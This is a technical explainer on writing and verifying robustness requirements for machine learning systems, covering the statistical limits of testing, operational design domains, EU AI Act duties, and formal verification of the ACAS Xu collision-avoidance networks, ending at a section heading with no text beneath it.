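# Specifying and verifying robustness requirements for machine learning systems whose failures cannot be fully mapped

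## What a robustness requirement says and why tests cannot map every failure

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes partly from a statistical model fitted to example data and partly from rules that programmers wrote. Such systems find pedestrians in camera images, read X-rays, filter internet traffic and answer questions. People use them in conditions that differ from those in the laboratory. For example, fog may come down, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a supplier may change a service the system relies on. Robustness is the ability to keep behaving acceptably through such changes. A robustness requirement states, in a form a tester can check, that a named system keeps a specified behaviour, to a specified acceptance level, under specified conditions.

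Engineers have long written safety requirements for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. They often defend them in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This practice is harder to apply to learned components. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data act as the specification of a learned component, and that specification always has gaps because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Nobody can test every combination either, so people have to write and check the requirement without knowing everything that makes the system fail.

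### The parts of a testable requirement

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, say that an assessor has to specify in advance the system or component under assessment, the behaviour it should show, the acceptance criterion, and the conditions. The conditions matter because evidence gathered under one set is often a poor guide to behaviour under another. For example, a classifier that handles noisy images may still fail on blurred ones.

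"The detector shall be robust to fog" settles none of this. A testable version, with figures that are only illustrative, might read:

> Release 4.2 of the pedestrian detector, running on the production camera and computer, shall report a pedestrian before the car comes within 40 metres, in at least 99% of approaches to a single adult in the lane, on urban roads in daylight, in fog with a visibility of 100 to 200 metres.

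A detector can fail this test. The requirement's limits are also clear, since it does not cover thicker fog, children, groups or driving at night. Those conditions need further requirements, or the car must be kept out of them. The unit of counting should be chosen as carefully as the percentage, because "99% of images" and "99% of approaches" are different requirements. A camera that takes 30 images a second records many images during one approach. A detector that misses the pedestrian in a tenth of them may still report her in time if the misses are scattered, but it will not if they all fall at the critical moment.

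The most important word in the rewritten sentence, "pedestrian", is still vague. In their literature survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) treat it as a concept that nobody can fully specify. It is unclear, for example, whether it includes a person on a scooter or a person half inside a car. In ordinary software, a fixed definition would settle the matter, but a learned detector gets its definition from the people who labelled its training images, and people label inconsistently. The survey cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. Although the experiment did not involve pedestrians, any percentage measured against human labels is affected by the errors in those labels.

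The survey's answer is partial specification, in which engineers write down the properties they can, such as that a pedestrian's limbs move as a jointed frame, and monitor the system in use to cover what they left out. Shahbeigi and Hawkins admit that it remains hard to decide when a partial specification is sufficient. They also point out that how much an error matters can depend on the scene. Missing a speed-limit sign is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one, so a single acceptance level for signs would be too strict for the empty highway or too loose for the busy one.

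### Perturbation, degradation, shift and attack

The conditions in a requirement can describe quite different things, and engineers check them by different means.

A small input perturbation is a change to one input within a stated size. If f(x) is the class that a network gives to an image x, the requirement is that f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. This requirement is precise enough for formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. But fog changes nearly every pixel, often by much more than any ε for which the requirement holds, so a proof about small perturbations may not cover any foggy images.

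Natural degradation comes from weather, darkness, dirt on a lens, a compressed image or an ageing sensor. Shahbeigi and Hawkins show bad-weather pictures in which a widely used detector, YOLOv4, misses the pedestrian. A requirement for this kind of degradation needs a physical scale, such as visibility in metres, and the tester needs real or convincingly simulated examples at different points on that scale.

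Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built and tested a model and the data it receives in use. Each input may look normal on its own. The National Academies trace the shift to three causes: training data that leave out part of the intended conditions, training in a simulator that differs from the world, and a change in how common the rare cases are. The last cause matters because statistical learning achieves a low overall error rate by doing better on common cases and worse on rare ones, so error rates rise when the rare cases become common. This often happens when a medical imaging system is trained at a university hospital and then installed at a hospital with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans.

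In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the input to cause a failure, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. The National Academies found that researchers had not pushed accuracy under attack much beyond 70% on RobustBench, a public benchmark for attacks on image classifiers. The statistics that work for fog don't work for attacks, because fog occurs at some rate regardless of the system's weak spots, while an attacker searches for them, however small they are. A requirement about attacks therefore specifies a threat model, meaning what the attacker knows and can do, instead of the frequency that a requirement about weather would specify.

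### The failure region and how often a system enters it

A system's failure region is the set of inputs and operating conditions under which it breaks its requirement, and the edge of that set is the failure boundary. For most systems, testers cannot map this boundary because there are too many possible inputs and conditions. There are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. A road camera produces a sequence of much larger images, and speed, weather and other drivers also vary. Any test programme can therefore sample only a tiny fraction of the possible cases.

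Testers can infer how a system will behave on untested inputs only if its behaviour varies somewhat smoothly from one input to another. For example, a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that software gives no such assurance because digital systems map inputs to outputs discontinuously. They fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and there is no identifiable stress that an engineer could increase until the system fails. The National Academies conclude that the safety of learned components depends on a similar assumption, that an input between training examples will get a response between the responses to those examples. They also conclude that some algorithms do not readily behave this way.

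Engineers narrow the problem by limiting the system to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it is meant to operate, such as road types, weather and speeds. The operational profile describes how often each kind of input or condition within the ODD occurs in use. If F is the failure region and P the operational profile, the probability of failure on a given occasion is P(F), the total probability that the profile assigns to the failure region.

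The same failure region can therefore be harmless in one place and serious in another. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred in thick fog and none otherwise. In an inland city where 0.1% of encounters with pedestrians happen in thick fog, it misses 1 in 100,000. On a coast where 5% do, it misses 1 in 2,000. Littlewood and Strigini note that in conventional software, too, the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another.

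The automotive standard ISO 21448, which dates from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as intended but its design is not good enough for the scene. It divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know of the scenario and whether the system is safe in it. Developers can manage known unsafe scenarios by redesigning the function or taking the scenario out of the ODD. Unknown unsafe scenarios are the part of the failure region that nobody has found, and developers search for them by driving, simulating and analysing. The standard allows some to remain if there is evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and judging that risk again involves probability.

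Testing finds new faults more slowly as it goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found and repaired early, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data on some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The National Academies add that many learned systems work in open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle, object or disease keep appearing even inside the ODD, so new unknown cases can arise after testers have found all the earlier ones.

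### What a clean test record shows

Testers who cannot map the failure region can still estimate how much probability it holds. Suppose they run n independent trials, drawn from the operational profile, on a system that fails each trial with an unknown probability p. The chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the largest p that escapes is the solution of

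(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Zero failures in n independent trials therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure probability. The 95% describes the method's reliability over repeated use. Testers who always reason this way will state a bound below the true value at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system meets the bound.

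To support the fog requirement's "at least 99% of approaches", the testers need about 300 approaches without a miss. If the detector misses once, they need 473 in total. They can run that many on a test track within weeks.

But the trials must be independent, and 300 consecutive video frames of one pedestrian are far from independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe such dependence with two quantities: X, the probability that a run fails, and Λ, the probability that a run fails when the one before it failed. If each run depends only on the one before it, it follows that n runs without a failure limit X to about 3/(n(1 − Λ)). When failures come in clusters, say with Λ = 0.9, this bound is ten times as high as the simple formula gives. The absence of failures is then weaker evidence, because the testers may just have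 missed the clusters.

For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. If the failure rate is a constant λ per hour, the chance of t hours without failure is e^(−λt), so after t failure-free hours the 95% upper bound on λ is about 3/t. The most quoted target in safety engineering, for civil transport aircraft, is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Supporting that target with 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours, which is roughly 342,000 years for one copy of the system or 342 years for a thousand copies running at once.

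In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that they do no worse, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take much longer. Testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, because the relative error at 95% confidence is 1.96 divided by the square root of the count. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A large commercial fleet gathers miles much faster, but passengers and other road users bear the risk in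 the meantime.

### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

Littlewood and Strigini defend a target of one failure per billion hours as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and the system in question is likely to be one of many critical ones on board. But they argue that nobody can show by testing that software meets the target.

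They put the argument in Bayesian terms, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with a particular kind of complete ignorance and then watches the system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand hours without failure justify even odds on another thousand, and an observer who wants even odds on a billion hours must first watch a billion. An observer can do better only by starting with strong beliefs. In one of their examples, the target is a median time to failure of a million hours and the budget allows a thousand hours of testing, so the observer must more or less believe that the system meets the target before the test begins.

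Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by calculating how long a tester would wait for a failure. A system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A test that stops at one failure also leaves very large statistical errors.

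Most of each paper explains why approaches to getting around this problem fail. One approach is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied it to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If the trend held, 23 repairs would bring the program to the target, but at ten inputs a second the testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault.

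Redundancy is another way around the limits of testing. Three teams write three versions of the program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about one in a hundred million. This figure depends on the versions failing independently. Without that assumption, the hourly failure probability could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason: some inputs are intrinsically hard, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. A modest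 test cannot establish independence either. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would overstate the system's reliability several hundred times over.

A good record with earlier products helps less than people expect. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that observer would then put the chance that the next product falls short at one in twelve. Proofs help more, but a proof is about a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which Littlewood and Strigini stress may not match the world.

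The argument concerns only what anyone can demonstrate before use, and some products do turn out to be extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but engineers could know this only because very many copies had been running. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for slow systems that testers can exercise quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing for the one-in-a-billion target would take only about 16 months. Flight controls and driving systems process many inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to them.

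About 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their basic argument about the limits of testing and corrected two misreadings of it. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the budget and the evidence, so they had never set a fixed number, though many authors had credited them with one. Others had used the argument to defend certification without any figures, because the figures are out of reach. Littlewood and Strigini think this is backwards, since a calculation showing that confidence is limited is useful to the regulator. They conceded that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is then whether the test harness is sound and whether the test oracle, the procedure that decides if each answer was right, is reliable. For a pedestrian detector, the oracle is human labelling,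 which is inconsistent.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at the most critical level, while another part acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that test results cannot support the reliability figures that avionics requires, but questions whether the software has to be so reliable. His doubt has some merit, since a software failure harms nobody if a pilot or a second device catches it, and an operator who repairs a fault after it first appears will not face it repeatedly. But the proof of safety then depends on catching failures and repairing faults, and someone has to test how well that works.

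Whether testing can verify a machine learning requirement depends on the failure rate the requirement allows. Testing can verify that a system handles 99% of foggy approaches correctly. It can also verify a rate of at most one failure in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. It cannot verify a rate of one in a billion, so anyone who claims that rate for a learned component needs another kind of evidence.

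### What changes after release

All these calculations assume that testers ran their trials on the system in use and drew them from its actual operational profile, but neither assumption holds in deployment.

Developers retrain models, repair faults and replace components. Strictly speaking, each new version starts with zero trials, and the developers have to argue that the old version's record still applies. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system, and that a long failure-free run after the repair seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. Any real developer would have replaced the software many times during the 12.5 years of Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical test.

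The profile changes with the seasons, when the system moves to a new town, and when the public learns how the machine behaves. The detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred in thick fog would get through 10,000 encounters in the inland city without a miss nine times out of ten, and the testers would correctly report an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on its miss rate there. That bound does not apply to the coast, where the true rate is 5 in 10,000. Records from actual use can correct the mistake of applying it there if they hold enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that sparse records of past failures can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions about self-driving cars, even when they try to use the data conservatively.

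Tests before release cannot find every failure, so designers add protection that works during use. A runtime monitor watches a system in operation and raises an alarm, rejects an input or triggers a fallback, which is the simpler or safer behaviour a system switches to when it cannot rely on the model. The National Academies describe a monitor for a car that may drive itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. The monitor takes the car's position from satellite navigation and uses a camera to measure the light and look for fog. In their example of a fallback, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead slows down until it can. Other monitors perform out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which checks for inputs unlike the training data. All of these protections can fail too. The fog monitor may rely on a learned vision component that makes its own errors. A network also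 tends to learn only the features that its training task requires, so OOD detection can miss a new input that differs in other ways.

Resources and dependencies set further limits. If a monitor needs 50 milliseconds per image and the camera delivers one every 33, engineers must check fewer images or choose a weaker monitor, and the requirement should state which. A dependency is anything outside the system on which its behaviour, or the evidence about it, relies, including the test tools. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, found 28 such tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. As of 21 January 2026, the main code of only five had changed in the past 180 days. An idle tool may still work, but developers cannot count on it to keep up with new model software or new attacks. Dependencies can also lead to common-cause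 failure, in which one event makes several components or vehicles fail together. For example, a thousand cars that rely on one mobile network cannot be treated as independent trials, because an outage could affect them all at once.

### What the law requires and what auditors want to see

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout the system's life. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which the Act says may involve backup or fail-safe plans. Providers that breach their duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article doesn't specify a failure rate,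 test conditions or a level of confidence, so providers must define most of the requirement themselves.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting harmonised standards to supply the missing detail. They missed their original deadline of 2025, and in October 2025 they adopted measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The delay helped persuade the EU to postpone the high-risk duties. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

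In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published the most systematic attempt so far to set out what an assessor should look for. They screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and drew from them 43 requirements for any robustness audit, which they define as a judgement on whether the available evidence supports a stated robustness claim. Several requirements address the difficulties above by requiring auditors to limit their conclusions to the conditions that testers examined, reassess after changes to the model or its surroundings, and report when limited time or computing power cut the testing short. The researchers then asked practitioners to rate the requirements. The 128 valid respondents agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of 5,504 ratings, and every requirement had at least 71% agreement.

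Those figures show little more than that the list sounds sensible to people in the field. The team invited 1,720 people, and about 8% responded. About 57% of the respondents were between 18 and 24 years old, and around 80% had three years or less of experience in assessing robustness. Nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit to see whether they catch failures that auditors would otherwise miss.

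The practitioners alone prompted the 44th requirement. Two of them commented that the list did not adequately cover external components, such as another company's model or programming interface, which an auditor is often not allowed to inspect. The researchers went back to the 74 studies, found support in six, and added a requirement that the auditor identify the external models, data, software, services and infrastructure on which the system depends, assess how a failure or change in them could alter its behaviour, and state how far limited access to them weakens the conclusion. They added this requirement after the survey, so no respondent rated it.

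## Formal proof for an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Formal verification is most practical when a network is small and each input is a physical quantity with a known range. Much of the research has used one such example, a set of networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, which large airliners already carry. ACAS Xu tells the drone (the "ownship") whether to turn away from another aircraft (the "intruder").

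Engineers worked out the advice in advance. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, which consists of situations, actions, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and rewards that penalise both near-collisions and needless alerts. A computer calculated a score for every action in every situation and stored the scores in a lookup table. For ACAS Xu the table takes more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that certified avionics hardware could not hold it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the proposed replacement, 45 neural networks that approximate the table and together take less than 3 megabytes.

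The networks do not imitate the tables exactly. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) trained similar networks on a table of climb and descent advice, and the networks chose the table's advisory 94.9% of the time. Evidence that a table is safe therefore doesn't show that the networks replacing it are safe.

Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder (ρ), the direction to the intruder (θ), the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's (ψ), and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has 300 hidden units in six layers and produces a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to run based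 on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which is rounded to one of nine values between 0 and 100 seconds.

Earlier certification work on such systems used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures, that many simulations would only show that the failure probability was below about two in a million. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out faults between the simulated points.

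### Requirements written as inequalities

Katz and colleagues published ten properties that the networks should have. Each gives a range for every input and a condition on the scores. In words, property 3 is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it becomes:

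> If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, ownship speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960, then the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

Property 8 concerns aircraft that are well separated in height, after a weak left advisory. The network should then advise either "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn. Its formal version applies to the single network for that previous advisory and a time of 100 seconds:

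> If 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −3.14 ≤ θ ≤ −2.36, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 and both speeds are between 600 and 1200, then either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" has the lowest score.

In both cases the wording is broader than the inequalities. Property 8's inequalities require the intruder to be behind the ownship, to its right and on nearly the same course, which the wording doesn't mention. The wording of property 3 would cover two slow drones a mile apart, but its inequalities cover only very fast aircraft that are very close. These aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet a second and are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn begun at that moment would move the ownship sideways by less than 25 feet, and engineers count anything within 500 feet at the same height as a near mid-air collision. The network can therefore satisfy property 3 without preventing any collisions in the range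 it covers. Property 5, about an intruder that is "near and approaching from the left", covers distances of 250 to 400 feet, which are already inside the 500-foot limit.

Local robustness, the requirement that no small perturbation of a given input changes the answer, has the same form. Katz and colleagues tested it at five arbitrary points on one network, letting each input value change by up to δ, with δ from 0.01 to 0.1. The network was robust at three points for every δ tested, and at the other two for 0.025 but not 0.05. At one of the first three, the proof took six seconds for the smallest δ and four hours for the largest. A global version, which compares every input with all its neighbours, requires two copies of the network in one problem, and they could prove it only for small networks.

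### How a verifier splits cases

The hidden units are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network with two of them is enough to show how a verifier works. Let the input x lie between −1 and 2, and let

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂.

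The output y must never exceed 1. A verifier can start by bounding each unit separately. Since h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, y lies between −1 and 2. The upper bound exceeds the limit but doesn't show a violation, because it combines h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0, and no single x produces both. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases, one with the first unit on and one with it off.

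If x ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0. Since x − 1 is then at most −1, the second unit also outputs 0, and y = 0. If x > 0, the first unit outputs x and the second could be on or off, so the verifier splits again. If 0 < x ≤ 1, the second unit is off and y = x, which is at most 1. If x > 1, the second unit is on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The requirement holds in all three cases, which cover every possible input, so the verifier has proved it.

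If the requirement were y ≤ 0.9, the middle case would violate it. The verifier would return a counterexample such as x = 0.95, and anyone could confirm it by running the network once on that input.

Two units have four combinations of on and off, but the example needed only three, because switching off the first unit also settled the second. In the worst case, no unit is settled early, and the number of combinations to check doubles with each added unit. For 300 units, that is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. They showed how to turn any puzzle of a standard logical type into a network and a property, so that an input of the kind being sought exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No known method solves all such puzzles in less than exponential time.

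Reluplex avoids most of the splitting in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It treats the sum entering each ReLU and the value leaving it as separate variables, which can be inconsistent at first. It then repairs the inconsistencies one by one and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds, as in the small example. After it had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds often made it unnecessary to split on any others.

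### Which properties held

| Property | Networks checked | Held | Failed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These results took a lot of computing time. Proving Property 1, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, took about four and a half days in total for the 41 networks on which it held.

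Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks that run after a turn advisory. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The property may have been stricter than the designers needed, but they decided this only after seeing it fail, which makes it hard to tell whether the requirement or the network was wrong.

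The failure of property 8 was a real fault. Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the researchers expected to remove it by retraining the network.

### From the network to the aircraft

Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks". Each covers a single run of a network, but an encounter involves many runs. The network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, and a second later the network receives new inputs that depend on the turn. A sequence of individually sensible advisories could still end in a collision. Engineers call an analysis of one run open-loop and an analysis that includes the aircraft's movement closed-loop.

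Julian and Kochenderfer built two systems for closed-loop analysis, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. They modelled them on early versions of ACAS X because parts of the real system were not public. Their method uses verifiers such as Reluplex to establish which advisories the networks can issue in a region of the encounter, then calculates every position the aircraft could reach next. When it can't calculate these positions exactly, it includes extra ones so that it doesn't miss any. If this set contains no near mid-air collision, the system is safe, provided that the aircraft move as the model assumes.

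The proofs show that both systems are safe within limits on how sharply the aircraft accelerate and turn. With looser limits, the analysis found potentially unsafe encounters. The method can also account for slow pilot responses and inaccurate sensors. But the proofs covered a narrow set of conditions. In HorizontalCAS, the ownship always flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, and in the VerticalCAS analysis, the intruder flew level.

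Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to verify the 45 original networks across the whole range of speeds. These networks came from an early prototype, so the results are not evidence about any system in service. Bak and Tran assumed, in the prototype's favour, that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and at once. A collision under these assumptions therefore can't be attributed to pilot or sensor error.

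Bak and Tran first used state quantization, rounding the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network. The rounded system has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on each relevant one instead of reasoning about its ReLUs. They then worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 small sets, according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were changing height relative to each other. For each set, the program computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, keeps only the positions from which the network would have issued the necessary advisory, and then goes back another second. If no positions are left, that collision can't happen. If the program gets back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a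 complete path from a normal start to a collision.

A path to a collision might exist only because of the rounding, so the program replays it on the original networks. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, the program rounds more finely and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original system.

The encounters usually led to a collision within a minute. In one, a slow ownship turns as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but too late to get clear. A longer range might fix that. Another is more worrying because the system turns the ownship back into the intruder's path when it was already moving out. Developers often judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them in simulation, and a system can do well by that measure while causing some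 collisions itself. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the range for that network input.

Bak and Tran obtained a safety proof for ownships flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet a second, they found another collision. The proof applies to the rounded system, so it would cover an aircraft only if the aircraft's system included the rounding step. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet a second cross a circle of 500-foot radius in half a second, so a collision could occur between checks.

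For comparison, they simulated random encounters in 100 batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft were at the same height, each batch contained 17 collisions on average, nearly all between a slow ownship and a fast intruder. When the aircraft were changing height, the average was 0.07, so a single batch had about a 93% chance of containing no collisions. None of the 150 million simulations at changing height produced a collision with the ownship flying faster than 343 feet a second, although the backward search found the one at 964.

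The two closed-loop studies don't contradict each other, because their conditions differ. When Bak and Tran used HorizontalCAS's fixed speeds, they proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. A claim that a network is "proved safe" means little without the speeds, the permitted manoeuvres and the version of the network.

### Proofs over real numbers, networks that round

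The small proof above used exact arithmetic. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. This can make a proved property false. Take a network with a single unit,

y = max(0, x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000,

and let x lie between 1 and 2. In exact arithmetic y equals x, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 1. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so the computer rounds x + 100,000,000 back to 100,000,000 and outputs 0. The property fails at every input for which the verifier proved it. The example is contrived, but smaller rounding errors occur in ordinary networks too, and they can change the advisory when two scores are almost equal.

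Verifiers also round numbers. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. The program measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and went back to the original equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues admit that this "does not guarantee soundness", meaning that the verifier could still report that a property holds when it doesn't. The 130 results in the "held" column are therefore very strong evidence, but not quite mathematical proof. Bak and Tran avoid part of the problem by running the network itself, although their program still calculates the aircraft's positions with rounded numbers.

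Rounding also causes trouble when researchers compare verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest that runs competing verifiers on the same problems. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the stated limits, within a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample had to lie exactly within the input limits, and the organisers ran it through one fixed version of the software that executes networks. If its output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier that found it still got its points, but the organisers did not use the result against verifiers that had claimed a proof. The organisers concede that for inputs this close to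 the boundary, the verdict can depend on the software that runs the network.

An engineer can reduce the risk by requiring a margin, such as a winning score that beats the others by more than the largest possible rounding error. Some verifiers account for rounding themselves. PyRAT's developers describe their French verifier as sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors.

### What current verifiers can handle

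ACAS Xu is now one of the easier verification problems. The 2026 competition included 186 combinations of its properties and networks, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three verifiers solved all of them, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. They found that the property held in 139 combinations and failed in 47. The best verifiers still split each problem into cases and bound the network's outputs, but they process many cases at once on graphics processors.

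The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%) in the main part of the competition. That figure slightly overstates the field's progress, since almost a third of the problems concerned text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. On a set of image classifiers chosen to be difficult, the winner solved 38 of 60 problems. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because some of the properties for that network let only one pixel vary.

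Eight of the competition's 13 verifiers gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug, and the winner did so once. Ladner and colleagues usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof counts as correct unless another verifier finds a counterexample. The competition therefore includes some artificial problems with known answers, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Such checks would also help with tools like Vibecheck, which came second with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

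### Why "pedestrian" is not a constraint

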